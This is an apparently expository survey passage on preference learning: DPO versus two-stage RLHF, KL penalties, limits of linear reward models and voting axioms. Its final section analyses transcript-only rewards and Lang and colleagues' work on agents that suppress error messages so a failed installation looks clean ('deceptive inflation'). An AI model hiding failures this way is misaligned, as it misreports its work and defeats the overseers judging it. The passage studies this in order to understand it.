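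In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as the older procedure or better. On summaries of Reddit posts, the language model GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. Both methods have the same optimum in theory, so these differences must come from imperfect fitting and training. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with unlimited data and perfect optimization, the two do equally well if the models can represent the true reward and its optimal policy, but not necessarily otherwise.

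The comparisons don't determine c(x). Adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the optimal policy. A score of 5 for a poem and 2 for medical advice therefore doesn't show that the poem is better, and a rule such as "reject anything below 3" can be stricter for one prompt than for another. This would matter to an agent that could choose which request to work on, but it makes no difference to a model that has to answer whatever prompt it gets.

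DPO fixes c(x) by convention, because the model's probabilities must add up to 1. The implicit reward then averages −β KL(π_ref‖π) under the reference, which is never positive. In the example it is −0.36. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) use this to explain why implicit rewards often fall during training, even for the responses people preferred.

The same paper shows that the implicit reward for a single token equals the token's true reward plus V(s′) − V(s), where V is the optimal value of a state, including the penalty. This is reward shaping with V as the potential. DPO can thus represent any reward on tokens up to shaping, but the original reward of each token can't be recovered from the implicit one. Still, when the researchers put a false salary and a false job level into a summary, the implicit rewards identified the incorrect words, although training had used only judgments of whole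 summaries.

Missing comparisons leave more than c(x) undetermined. If people compare only the first and third responses in the example, (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) fit their choices equally well with β = 1. Both make the third response three times as likely as the first. Which of the two results from training then depends on how the network generalizes.

### The same answer to two paraphrases

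Suppose two prompts paraphrase the same yes-or-no question. The designer doesn't mind which answer the model gives, as long as it gives the same answer to both. This resembles the spelling example, except that the two choices occur in separate episodes.

Call the four deterministic policies YY, YN, NY and NN, where the first letter is the answer to the first prompt. The expected reward is a sum with one term for each prompt. For a policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt, the KL divergence on that prompt is log(1/π_ref(answer)), so the penalty is also a sum with one term for each prompt. Whatever the reward,

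V(YY) + V(NN) = V(YN) + V(NY),

where V is now the whole KL-regularized objective. YY and NN therefore can't both be better than YN and NY, just as in the exclusive-or task. The complete history in each state doesn't help, because neither transcript contains the other answer.

Randomizing doesn't guarantee agreement either. If the model says yes to the first prompt with probability p and to the second with probability q, its answers in separate conversations agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is 1 only if p and q are both 1 or both 0. Suppose the reference model says yes 60% of the time to the first prompt and 40% of the time to the second. A reward that scores yes and no equally leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the answers agree only 48% of the time.

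The designer can get nearly perfect agreement by rewarding the same answer on both prompts, but must then choose which answer to favor. If both questions appear in one conversation, the designer can instead reward matching answers. When the reference model answers the two questions independently, a reward of 5 for a match with β = 1 raises agreement within that conversation from 48% to 99%. But whichever question comes first, the optimally trained model answers yes to it about half the time. The first answers in separate conversations that begin with different paraphrases therefore still agree only about half the time.

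A training penalty could instead compare answers from separate conversations. How often those answers agree depends on products of the policy's probabilities, so such a penalty isn't an expected reward on single transcripts.

### Certainty only in the limit

The KL-regularized optimum gives some probability to every response the reference can produce. If the reference can produce more than one, no finite reward makes a deterministic policy optimal while β is positive. Suppose the goal is for the policy to always produce the third response in the example, and the other two have equal rewards. The third response's reward must exceed theirs by 8.3β for it to occur 99.9% of the time, and by 15.2β for it to occur 99.9999% of the time.

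The same is true of a strict ban. If the reward is 0 for the first response and 1 for the other two, the optimal policy still gives the first response 27% of the time with β = 1 and about 0.005% with β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches (0, 0.6, 0.4), which is the reference with the banned response removed and the others in their original proportions. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model and proves that, of all policies that never give an invalid response, it is the closest to the reference in KL divergence.

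With β at exactly zero, every mixture of the second and third responses is optimal, and the reward no longer favors the original proportions. A very small β can also fail to preserve those proportions if training can't reach the ideal policy. In one of Dymetman's examples, three of five responses are valid. One imperfect policy gives a valid response 93% of the time and nearly keeps the original proportions of the valid responses. Another gives a valid response 98% of the time, but it gives the same response 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher on the objective when β is below about 0.064, so lowering β to reduce errors can also reduce variety.

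If people always prefer response A to response B, DPO drives the probability of B toward zero at any β, because the Bradley–Terry model fits best when the difference in reward is infinite. The same applies to a pair that only one person has judged. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) describes an alternative called IPO, which aims for a finite difference between the log-probability ratios of the two responses. But it warns that controlling this difference doesn't by itself keep the model near the reference when comparisons are sparse.

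### Targets on proportions

Some goals specify what share of responses should have a certain feature. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) used a version of the language model GPT-2 that wrote biographies. Only 7.4% of the biographies were about women, and one of the paper's targets was to raise that share to 50%.

Without a KL penalty, a reward for writing about women can't make a 50% share of biographies about women the only optimum, because if 50% is optimal, every other share is too. With a KL penalty of weight β, a reward of λ for each biography about a woman multiplies the odds of a biography being about a woman by exp(λ/β). The odds have to rise from 7.4:92.6 to 1:1, a factor of 12.5, so with β = 1 a reward of about 2.53 makes the optimal share 50%.

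For several features φ₁, …, φ_k, the reward is the weighted sum λ₁φ₁ + … + λ_kφ_k. With β = 1, its optimum p is proportional to π_ref exp(λ·φ). If p meets the targets, it is also the closest policy to the reference that does. To see why, let q be any other policy that meets them. Then

KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖π_ref),

because log(p/π_ref) is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and therefore has the same average under q and p. The first term on the right is positive, so q is farther from the reference.

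Khalifa and colleagues find the weights λ by sampling texts from the reference, weighting each text by exp(λ·φ), and adjusting λ until the weighted averages match the targets. They then train a model to approximate p. The table gives their results for the single target on women and for a separate experiment with four targets at once.

| Share of biographies | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
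| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| Science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Business | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |

The trained models moved toward every target but fell well short of three of them. The distribution p itself meets the targets, so the shortfall doesn't show that the reward class is too small. Khalifa and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of turning p into a model that can generate text. In their hardest case, the target was biographies only of scientists, half of them women, and the trained model reached 74.7% scientists and 28.8% women. Also, finite weights can only approach a target of 100%.

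Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, extended the approach to models with up to nine billion parameters and hundreds of targets at once. Their condition for suitable weights to exist is that the target lies in the relative interior of the set of achievable averages. With a penalty, finite weights therefore reach the interior and approach the boundary only in the limit, whereas the earlier result showed that the optima of nontrivial linear rewards without a penalty all lie on the boundary.

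The weights become harder to estimate as the number of targets grows. The target averages must lie within the range that the sampled texts cover. In a simulation by Smith and colleagues, this method stopped working beyond about 30 targets. A second method handled up to 1,000 by directly penalizing the squared difference between the model's averages and the targets.

Meeting a target average requires less than matching a whole policy. Li and colleagues pair each class of linear rewards with the class of policies that those rewards make optimal, and this policy class can be narrow. Suppose the only feature in the three-response example marks the third response. With β = 1, a reward of 1.79 for this feature raises that response's probability to the desired 60% and gives the policy (0.25, 0.15, 0.6). No reward in this class can produce (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), because the first two responses always keep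 their original ratio of 5 to 3.

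## 2023 to 2026: reward models that cannot fit the true reward

The results on the KL-regularized objective allowed the reward to be any function of the prompt and response. A real reward model can compute only some of these functions. Developers usually build one from a pretrained language model by replacing its last layer, which predicts the next token, with a layer that outputs a single score. The rest of the network turns the prompt and response into a list of features, and the score is often a weighted sum of these features.

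Dong, Yu and Poupart point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) that a reward model always gives the same score to two responses with the same features. Training can change the features, but a network of limited size may still miss distinctions that matter. A reward model can also be much smaller than the model it is used to train. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 project that used a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter language model.

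### A summary that covers both sides

Suppose a prompt asks for a short summary of a debate, and two features measure how much of each side's case a response covers. The possible responses are an empty one (0, 0), two one-sided ones (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a balanced one (0.45, 0.45). These are the numbers from the earlier example of a day split between two projects. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, the reference policy gives each response 25% of the time, and β is 1. The optimal policy then gives the balanced response with probability

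exp(0.45(w₁ + w₂)) / (1 + exp(w₁) + exp(w₂) + exp(0.45(w₁ + w₂))).

For any given sum of the weights, exp(w₁) + exp(w₂) is smallest when the weights are equal, so the best choice has w₁ = w₂ = w. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(0.9w) gives

1 / (1 + exp(−0.9w) + 2 exp(0.1w)).

The denominator is smallest when 0.9 exp(−0.9w) = 0.2 exp(0.1w), which means exp(w) = 4.5. The best weights are therefore w₁ = w₂ = ln 4.5, or about 1.50, and with them the policy gives the balanced response 27.9% of the time. Changing β doesn't raise this limit, because only the ratio of the weights to β matters. A better reference policy does raise it. If the reference policy gives the balanced response half the time and the other three equally often, the best weights increase the balanced response's share to 54%.

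Human comparisons may not even lead to the best weights. Suppose people always prefer the balanced response to the other three and a one-sided response to the empty one, and choose evenly between the two one-sided ones. If they compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives both features a weight of about 3.29. The one-sided responses then score 3.29 and the balanced one scores 2.96. After training, the model gives the balanced response 26% of the time and each one-sided response 36% of the time. The balanced response's share has barely changed, even though everyone prefers it, and more comparisons of the same kind would lead to the same weights. As with the two projects, adding the smaller of the two feature values as another feature would solve this.

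### When the reward class or the policy class is too small

In theory, direct preference optimization (DPO) does as well as the two-stage method of fitting a reward model and then training a policy on it, provided that the models can represent the true reward and its optimal policy. Shi and colleagues also analyzed the cases where the true reward lies outside the reward class, the optimal policy lies outside the policy class, or both. They assume unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference policy, perfect optimization, and people who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. They judge each policy by its KL-regularized objective under the true reward.

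In one of their examples, two good responses have a reward of 1 and a bad response has a reward of 0. The bad response's features are the average of the good ones' features, so any linear reward gives it the average of their scores. The table shows the value each method achieves here with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1. The restricted policies are those that some linear reward makes optimal.

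| | Any reward allowed | Linear rewards only |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy allowed | Two-stage 0.96, DPO 0.96 | Two-stage 0.67, DPO 0.96 |
| Restricted policies | Two-stage 0.89, DPO 0.67 | Two-stage 0.67, DPO 0.67 |

People choose each good response over the bad one 73% of the time. If a linear reward scores one good response above the bad one, it must score the other good response below the bad one by the same amount. The linear reward that best fits the comparisons therefore gives all three responses the same score, so training leaves the policy the same as the reference policy. That policy gives a good response two-thirds of the time, for a value of 0.67.

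DPO with restricted policies ends at the same tie. The two-stage method does better because it first learns the true reward and then searches for the restricted policy with the highest value. No restricted policy can favor both good responses, but some restricted policy can give one of them almost every time, for a value of 0.89.

When a class is too small, the general results follow the same pattern:

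- If only the policy class is too small, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, because it finds the best available policy for the true reward.
- If only the reward class is too small, DPO does at least as well, because its policy can fit the comparisons exactly.
- If both are too small, the methods tie when each reward in one class corresponds to a policy in the other. Otherwise, either can win.

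The two-stage method can even outperform DPO by luck when its reward model is bad. Suppose the reward class in the example contains only one reward, which assigns 0.1 to one good response, 0 to the bad one and −0.1 to the other good one. The two-stage method then reaches 0.73, while DPO with the restricted policies stays at 0.67.

Online DPO collects new comparisons of the current model's own responses during training. Shi and colleagues give a case where it outperforms both RLHF and standard DPO when the reward and policy classes are too small. Online DPO doesn't always help when only the policy class is too small, even with a sampling scheme designed to make it approximate the true objective.

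They tested these predictions with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, using another model's harmlessness score as the true reward. They weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. The two-stage method beat online DPO when only the policy was weak. Online DPO won when only the reward model was weak, and also when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two. These models are small, but the paper lists several larger studies with similar patterns.

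### The choice of comparisons

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO picks the available implicit reward whose predicted choices are closest to people's choices in KL divergence, with each pair of responses weighted by its number of comparisons. The weights don't matter if the true reward is available, but if it isn't, the pairs people compare most can determine which response the model ends up favoring.

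In their example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference policy is uniform. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Making A more likely relative to C therefore makes B less likely relative to C by the same factor. The table gives the results for β = 1.

| Comparisons | A | B | C | Average reward |
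|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| Only A against C | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| All pairs equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |

When trained only on comparisons of A and C, DPO correctly learns that people prefer A to C, but the restricted policy makes it favor A over B as well. The average reward falls below the reference policy's, even though every comparison was correct. The two-stage method avoids this if it learns the true reward, because it can always choose the reference policy, which has no KL penalty. The average reward of the policy it chooses, minus the KL penalty, is therefore at least the reference policy's average reward.

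Gopalan and colleagues propose a version of DPO with extra variables that let the fitted reward move outside the restricted set in a controlled way. In their tests on language models, this version matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

### Majorities that go in a circle

A reward model that gives each response a single score cannot fit some patterns of preferences, however large its network is. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle.

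In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score difference of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three differences around the cycle would have to add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three responses the same score, so the trained model keeps the reference policy's proportions among them.

Dong and colleagues use this example to study how features affect the fit. A reward model's excess loss is how much worse it predicts choices than the true probabilities would. They split this loss into an embedding loss, which comes from responses that share the same features, and an agreement cost, which comes from choices that no score can match even after averaging over such responses.

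If the features don't distinguish A from C, the cycle is no longer visible. Two-thirds of people prefer A to B and one-third prefer C to B, so on average people seem indifferent between B and the merged pair. The loss on each pair is 0.057, all of it embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three responses, the loss is still 0.057, but all of it is agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on each of the two parts. As features become more detailed, the first bound falls and the second rises. In experiments on synthetic data and on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. They conclude that more detailed features can make a reward model worse.

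However, if the richer features keep all the information in the poorer ones, a flexible score layer can still compute every score it could before, so the lowest possible loss can't rise with unlimited data and a perfect fit. An increase in total loss must have another cause, such as an imperfect fit. Removing features hides a cycle but doesn't resolve it. Some researchers instead train models to predict the choice between two responses directly, and these models can represent a cycle.

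### A unanimous choice that the reward reverses

A linear reward model can go wrong even if each person's preferences are linear. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, treat annotators as voters who each rank responses by some weighted sum of the same features. The learned reward must also be a weighted sum. They ask whether it satisfies two standard requirements from the theory of voting:

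- Pareto optimality. If everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency. If some linear reward agrees with the majority on every pair, the learned reward must rank the responses the same way.

They prove that fitting a linear reward by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can violate both. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, suggest thinking of the voters as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose two-thirds of comparisons depend only on helpfulness, one-third depend only on harmlessness, and every pair appears equally often. The table shows four responses and their rewards under the Bradley–Terry fit.

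| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| R | 1 | −1 | 0.39 |
| S | 10 | −2 | 0.84 |

Q is better than P on both principles but receives a lower reward. The fitted weights are about 0.006 for helpfulness and −0.39 for harmlessness, although no comparison favors a response because it is less harmless.

This happens because the comparisons record only which response is better, not by how much. On every pair except P and Q, two-thirds of comparisons favor the more helpful response, so the ideal difference in reward is 0.69. Differences in helpfulness on those pairs range from 0.9 to 10, but differences in harmlessness range only from 1 to 2.1. A negative weight on harmlessness therefore produces more even differences in reward than a positive weight on helpfulness does. Ranking P and Q in the wrong order adds little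 to the loss because they are similar.

The violation occurs because the class of reward functions is restricted. Ge and colleagues note that if the reward can be any function, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that satisfies Pareto optimality. The example does have a suitable linear reward, since a weight of 1 on helpfulness alone ranks the responses S, R, Q, P, in agreement with every majority.

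One attempted remedy is to use only the direction of each majority, not its size. A loss of this kind satisfies majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that no rule based only on majority directions always satisfies Pareto optimality when the result must be linear. If no linear reward produces the majority ranking, the rule has to reverse some pair, and the majority directions don't show whether people were unanimous about that pair.

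Their rule gives each response a Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority. It considers only linear rankings that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that at least one of these rankings puts first, it picks the one with the highest Copeland score, then fills second place the same way from the rankings that agree with that choice, and so on. In the example the scores are 3 for S, 2 for R, 1 for Q and 0 for P, so the rule returns S, R, Q, P. It satisfies both requirements and runs in polynomial time, but it requires every voter's ranking to be linear in the features.

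Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail for more flexible rewards, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and bounded parameters. Their counterexample for polynomials of degree d needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. Raising the degree can prevent the failure for a given set of responses, but a larger set can cause it again.

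They also propose changing the data instead of the model. Comparisons with large feature differences, or in directions that come up often, have more influence on a linear fit. In the example, the difference between P and S is about 70 times as long as the one between P and Q. If all differences have the same length and their directions are uniformly distributed, a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality under suitable assumptions, though majority consistency can still fail. Real sets of responses never meet these conditions exactly, but the result is a reason to balance the comparisons in length and direction.

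In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop the assumption that voters' rankings are linear. They add a separate correction, called slack, to each response's linear score and use linear programming to find the smallest total slack that satisfies the voting requirements. Before doing this, they remove enough majority preferences to break any cycles, but keep all unanimous ones.

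They also give a test of whether a linear reward can satisfy all the remaining preferences. For each preference, subtract the features of the worse response from those of the better one. A linear reward exists if and only if no combination of these differences, with non-negative weights that aren't all zero, adds up to zero. The balanced summary fails this test. Its differences from the other three responses are (−0.55, 0.45), (0.45, −0.55) and (0.45, 0.45). Adding the first two to 2/9 of the third gives zero.

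The corrections apply only to responses in the data, so a model in use relies on the linear part alone. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for each preference that the linear part gets wrong. They tested the method on people's rankings of statements written by a language model, with 500 questions, 2,000 statements and 768 features. The linear part reversed 1.4% of the preferences, compared with 17.5% for a linear Bradley–Terry fit. The rewards were fitted to these same preferences, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles new responses.

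### The case for a small reward class

A restricted class can also help, because it leaves fewer wrong answers to rule out. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* to explain why training with a reward model usually beats fitting a policy directly. This is puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from. They prove that the two approaches give the same policy if the rewards and policies correspond exactly and the optimization is perfect.

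Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a response is often easier than writing one. In a maze, a reward function only has to check that a path reaches the goal without going through a wall, whereas a policy has to choose the right direction in every square. If training tends to find simple reward functions, the second stage only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the two-stage method gives the same result as fitting a policy directly to the comparisons while allowing only those policies.

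They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with the Pythia family of language models. To make the comparison fair, they used DPO for both approaches and trained the policies and reward models from the same starting model on the same data. In the online version, the current model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the online version's summaries more often, by 10 to 12 percentage points. The gap stayed about the same when they reduced the training data.

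Several other explanations fit the results poorly:

- More training steps: the online version won even with the same number of steps.
- More examples for the policy: nearly tripling the number of prompts barely improved the online version.
- More varied data for the reward model: the online version still improved on DPO when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries.

Reward models that score the whole response were better than those that add up a policy's log-probabilities for each token, both at predicting held-out choices and at picking the best of several summaries. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple.

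The explanation also predicts that the advantage will disappear when judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, the online version's advantage was about one point at most. The online version also had no advantage when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's words match those of a human-written one. To judge by this measure, a reward model needs the human summary, and a model that has the human summary can copy it.

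Another possible explanation for the result of the second test is that the reward model learned ROUGE-L badly, because it reads only the post and the new summary, not the human-written one. Swamy and colleagues don't directly measure how simple the learned rewards are. They present their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it.

Shi and colleagues give a more precise reason why a policy can be harder to learn than a reward. Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 1 if the second is "yes". The reference model outputs "yes" 90% of the time after the first token A, and 10% of the time after B. The reward doesn't depend on the first token, but with β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by 2.2, because A makes "yes" more likely. DPO has to learn this adjustment from the comparisons, whereas a reward model doesn't.

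The paper compares how much data each method needs on a similar two-token task. The reward for the first token depends on only k of d features, and the reward for the second is already known. With n comparisons, a reward model restricted to k features has an average squared error of roughly k log(d)/n or less, while DPO's error is at least about d/n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the two numerators are about 345 and 1,000, ignoring constants. The paper cites a study in which effective reward models used 4.2% to 7.5% of their features, so 50 out of 1,000 is a realistic share.

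This advantage depends on finding the right k features, which is usually impractical when there are many to choose from. A faster method, which penalizes the total size of the weights, has a guaranteed error of √(k log(d)/n). The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least about d², or a million comparisons in this example. The faster method's guarantee is then 0.019, which is worse than the lower bound of 0.001 for DPO, so the proof doesn't establish an advantage for the faster method. But in experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model did learn preferences more accurately than DPO when data was scarce.

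A small reward class also helps with learning from demonstrations. Suppose the true reward is one of N candidates with values between 0 and 1. By a standard bound, ln(2N/δ)/(2ε²) demonstrations are enough to estimate the expert's value under every candidate to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. A learner that plays Syed and Schapire's game against these candidates then achieves a value at most 2ε below the expert's, whichever candidate is true.

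With a million candidates, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 3,500 demonstrations, and doubling the number of candidates adds about 140. The number of possible policies doesn't affect how many demonstrations are needed. But the learner must be able to compute the value of its own policy under each candidate, which requires knowing the transition probabilities in a problem with many steps.

The true reward must also be among the candidates. If the candidates for the debate summaries are all weighted sums with non-negative weights, the learner can meet the guarantee without ever writing the balanced summary that people want. It can toss a coin between the two one-sided summaries, as Syed and Schapire's apprentice did with the two projects.

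## 2024 to 2026: rewards that see only the transcript

Many language models now work as agents that run commands and edit files, and whoever judges them often reads only a record of the episode. A transcript-only reward depends only on that text, not on the hidden state of the world or the model's internal activations. If the state is defined as the text so far, any function of the text is a Markov reward. But the text may omit the fact that determines whether the agent did well, in which case even a reward model that fits its data perfectly can fail.

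### Policies that leave the same transcript

Let P_π(t) be the probability that policy π produces transcript t, and let f(t) be the reward for that transcript. The expected reward is

V(π) = Σ f(t) · P_π(t).

This formula depends on the policy only through P_π, so two policies with the same distribution of transcripts have the same value under every transcript-only reward. If only one of them is acceptable, no such reward can make it optimal without making the other optimal too, however large the network or the set of comparisons.

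Suppose an agent hits an error while installing a program. It can repair the error, or it can redirect the error message where nobody will read it. If the log contains only messages, both policies leave the same clean log, so any reward based only on the transcript must score them equally. Such a reward also can't distinguish between two models that write identical text for different internal reasons, or capture modal tasks, which concern what an agent could have done.

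Real repairs sometimes fail, which puts the honest agent at a disadvantage. Suppose an honest repair works 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the error in the log. An agent that hides errors always produces a clean log, and one that does nothing always leaves the error visible. If a clean log scores c and a log with an error scores e, then

V(repair) = 0.8c + 0.2e = 0.8 V(hide) + 0.2 V(do nothing).

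The reward for repairing is a weighted average of the rewards for hiding and doing nothing, so repairing can be optimal only if all three tie. Otherwise, hiding is optimal if clean logs score higher, and doing nothing is optimal if they score lower.

A KL penalty can keep a policy repairing errors honestly if the reference policy rarely hides them. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy repairs the error 90% of the time, does nothing 9% of the time and hides it 1% of the time. If a clean log scores 5 more than a log with an error, the optimal policy repairs the error 97% of the time and hides it 3% of the time. If a clean log scores 50 more, the optimal policy hides the error 99.6% of the time.

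The designer can also add evidence to the transcript, such as the output of a test that passes only if the program works. This separates the two policies as long as the agent can't fake the output.

### A person who judges from the log

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes training on comparisons by people who see only part of each episode. An episode is a state sequence s with true total reward G(s). The person sees only the observations O(s), such as the lines of a log, and forms a belief about which state sequences could have produced them. The person then compares episodes as in the Bradley–Terry model, using the expected total reward under this belief instead of G(s).

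Standard training from human feedback assumes that the person saw everything. If each state always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons lead the learner to the following function, up to a constant:

G_obs(s) = the person's expected value of G after seeing O(s).

Training then maximizes J_obs(π), the average of G_obs under the policy, instead of the true average J(π). Direct preference optimization has the same problem because it fits the same comparisons. The two averages would agree if the person knew exactly which policy produced the episodes and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

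They split the person's mistakes into two quantities:

- The overestimation error E⁺(s) is G_obs(s) − G(s) if this is positive, and zero otherwise.
- The underestimation error E⁻(s) is G(s) − G_obs(s) if this is positive, and zero otherwise.

Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) are the averages of these errors under a policy π. Compared with a truly optimal policy π*, π shows **deceptive inflation** if it has a higher Ē⁺ and a higher J_obs. It shows **overjustification** if it has a lower Ē⁻ and a lower J. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. The student spends the whole hour explaining last week's work, which could be explained in 15 minutes. This informs the advisor better but leaves no time to plan. Neither definition involves intent, so a policy can show deceptive inflation without aiming to deceive.

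Their main theorem concerns a policy π that maximizes J_obs but is not truly optimal, and a truly optimal policy π* that doesn't maximize J_obs. It says that π must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻ for every episode. Averaging this under each policy and subtracting gives

[J_obs(π) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π)] = [Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π)].

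Both brackets on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. If π has the higher overestimation error, this is deceptive inflation, because π also has the higher J_obs. If π has the lower underestimation error, this is overjustification, because π also has the lower J.

### Hiding a failed installation

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for computing on its chips. Success is worth 10 and a visible failure is worth −5. The agent can suppress error messages, and a failure hidden this way is worth −5 − r, where r is how much the person reading the log dislikes the concealment. If the log mentions only the drivers, the person suspects a hidden failure with some probability and otherwise assumes the agent stopped after the drivers.

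Suppose that r = 1, the installation succeeds half the time, and the person's suspicion is 50%. An episode with a hidden failure has a true total of 1 − 6 = −5, but the person estimates it at −2, the average of two equally likely totals, −5 and 1. An episode with a visible failure totals −4, and the person estimates it correctly. Hiding the failure therefore lowers the true total by 1 while raising the person's estimate by 2.

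The table gives the values for this case and for another in which success is rare and the person is very suspicious.

| After installing the drivers | True value (50% success) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (10% success) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

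In the first case, training selects the policy that suppresses errors, which is deceptive inflation with an average overestimation error of 1.5. Suppressing errors looks better than normal logging whenever the person's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 83% for r = 1 and 50% for r = 5.

In the second case, the agent should stop, but stopping looks like a hidden failure. Training instead selects an attempt with normal logging, which is a bad gamble but shows that the agent isn't hiding errors. This is overjustification. Making the evaluator more or less suspicious would not help here. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one-third, stopping is best, yet suppressing errors always looks better because it produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success.

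A second example concerns NumPy, a Python library that by default leaves no message when it installs successfully. The agent can install it quietly, install it with a long log that the person would rather not read, or skip it. A quiet success leaves the same log as skipping, and a failure appears in the log, so installing quietly never looks like the best choice, even when it is. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the long log, training selects skipping if the person is more than 30% confident that silence means success, and the long log if that confidence is below 30%.

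### Correcting for what the person missed

A learner might do better if it knew exactly what the person believes after seeing each log. Lang and colleagues prove that another total reward G̃ then fits all the comparisons if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. It must be the total of some reward on states, and the person's expected value of G′ must be zero for every possible log. In their notation, G′ belongs to ker B ∩ im Γ, where B is the matrix of the person's beliefs and Γ turns rewards on states into totals. The comparisons determine G up to a constant exactly when zero is the only such G′.

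Other reward functions also fit the person's comparisons in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the person considers the two cases equally likely, one can add 100 to the reward for success with errors suppressed and subtract 100 from the reward for success with normal logging. The person's comparisons stay the same, but the optimal policy now suppresses errors. This change resembles redistributing reward over next states, with the person's beliefs in place of the transition probabilities.

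In the NumPy example, G′ can only be zero. Logs with a single explanation determine the total for skipping, up to a constant, and the person's known belief then determines the total for a quiet success. So whether feedback is sufficient depends on which events look alike as well as how many do.

Lang and colleagues tested both approaches on four cases, the two in the table and two with NumPy. They fitted rewards to the exact choice probabilities of a simulated person and computed the optimal policy. Standard training chose the wrong policy in all four cases. A learner that knew the person's beliefs chose the right one in three and failed in the CUDA case where the success probability is 50%. The theory leaves the reward ambiguous in that case and in one of the three successes, so Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck. These experiments check the mathematics in tiny environments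 and don't measure how often it applies to language models.

Nobody knows a real person's beliefs exactly, but Lang and colleagues prove that when G′ can only be zero, sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's result that no useful bound exists for errors in the discount factor, however small. Lang and colleagues' bound can still be large if the belief matrix comes close to leaving the reward ambiguous. A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), gives a guarantee that requires the assumed belief model to cover the person's actual beliefs. Standard training violates this condition by assuming full observation, and so learns G_obs again.

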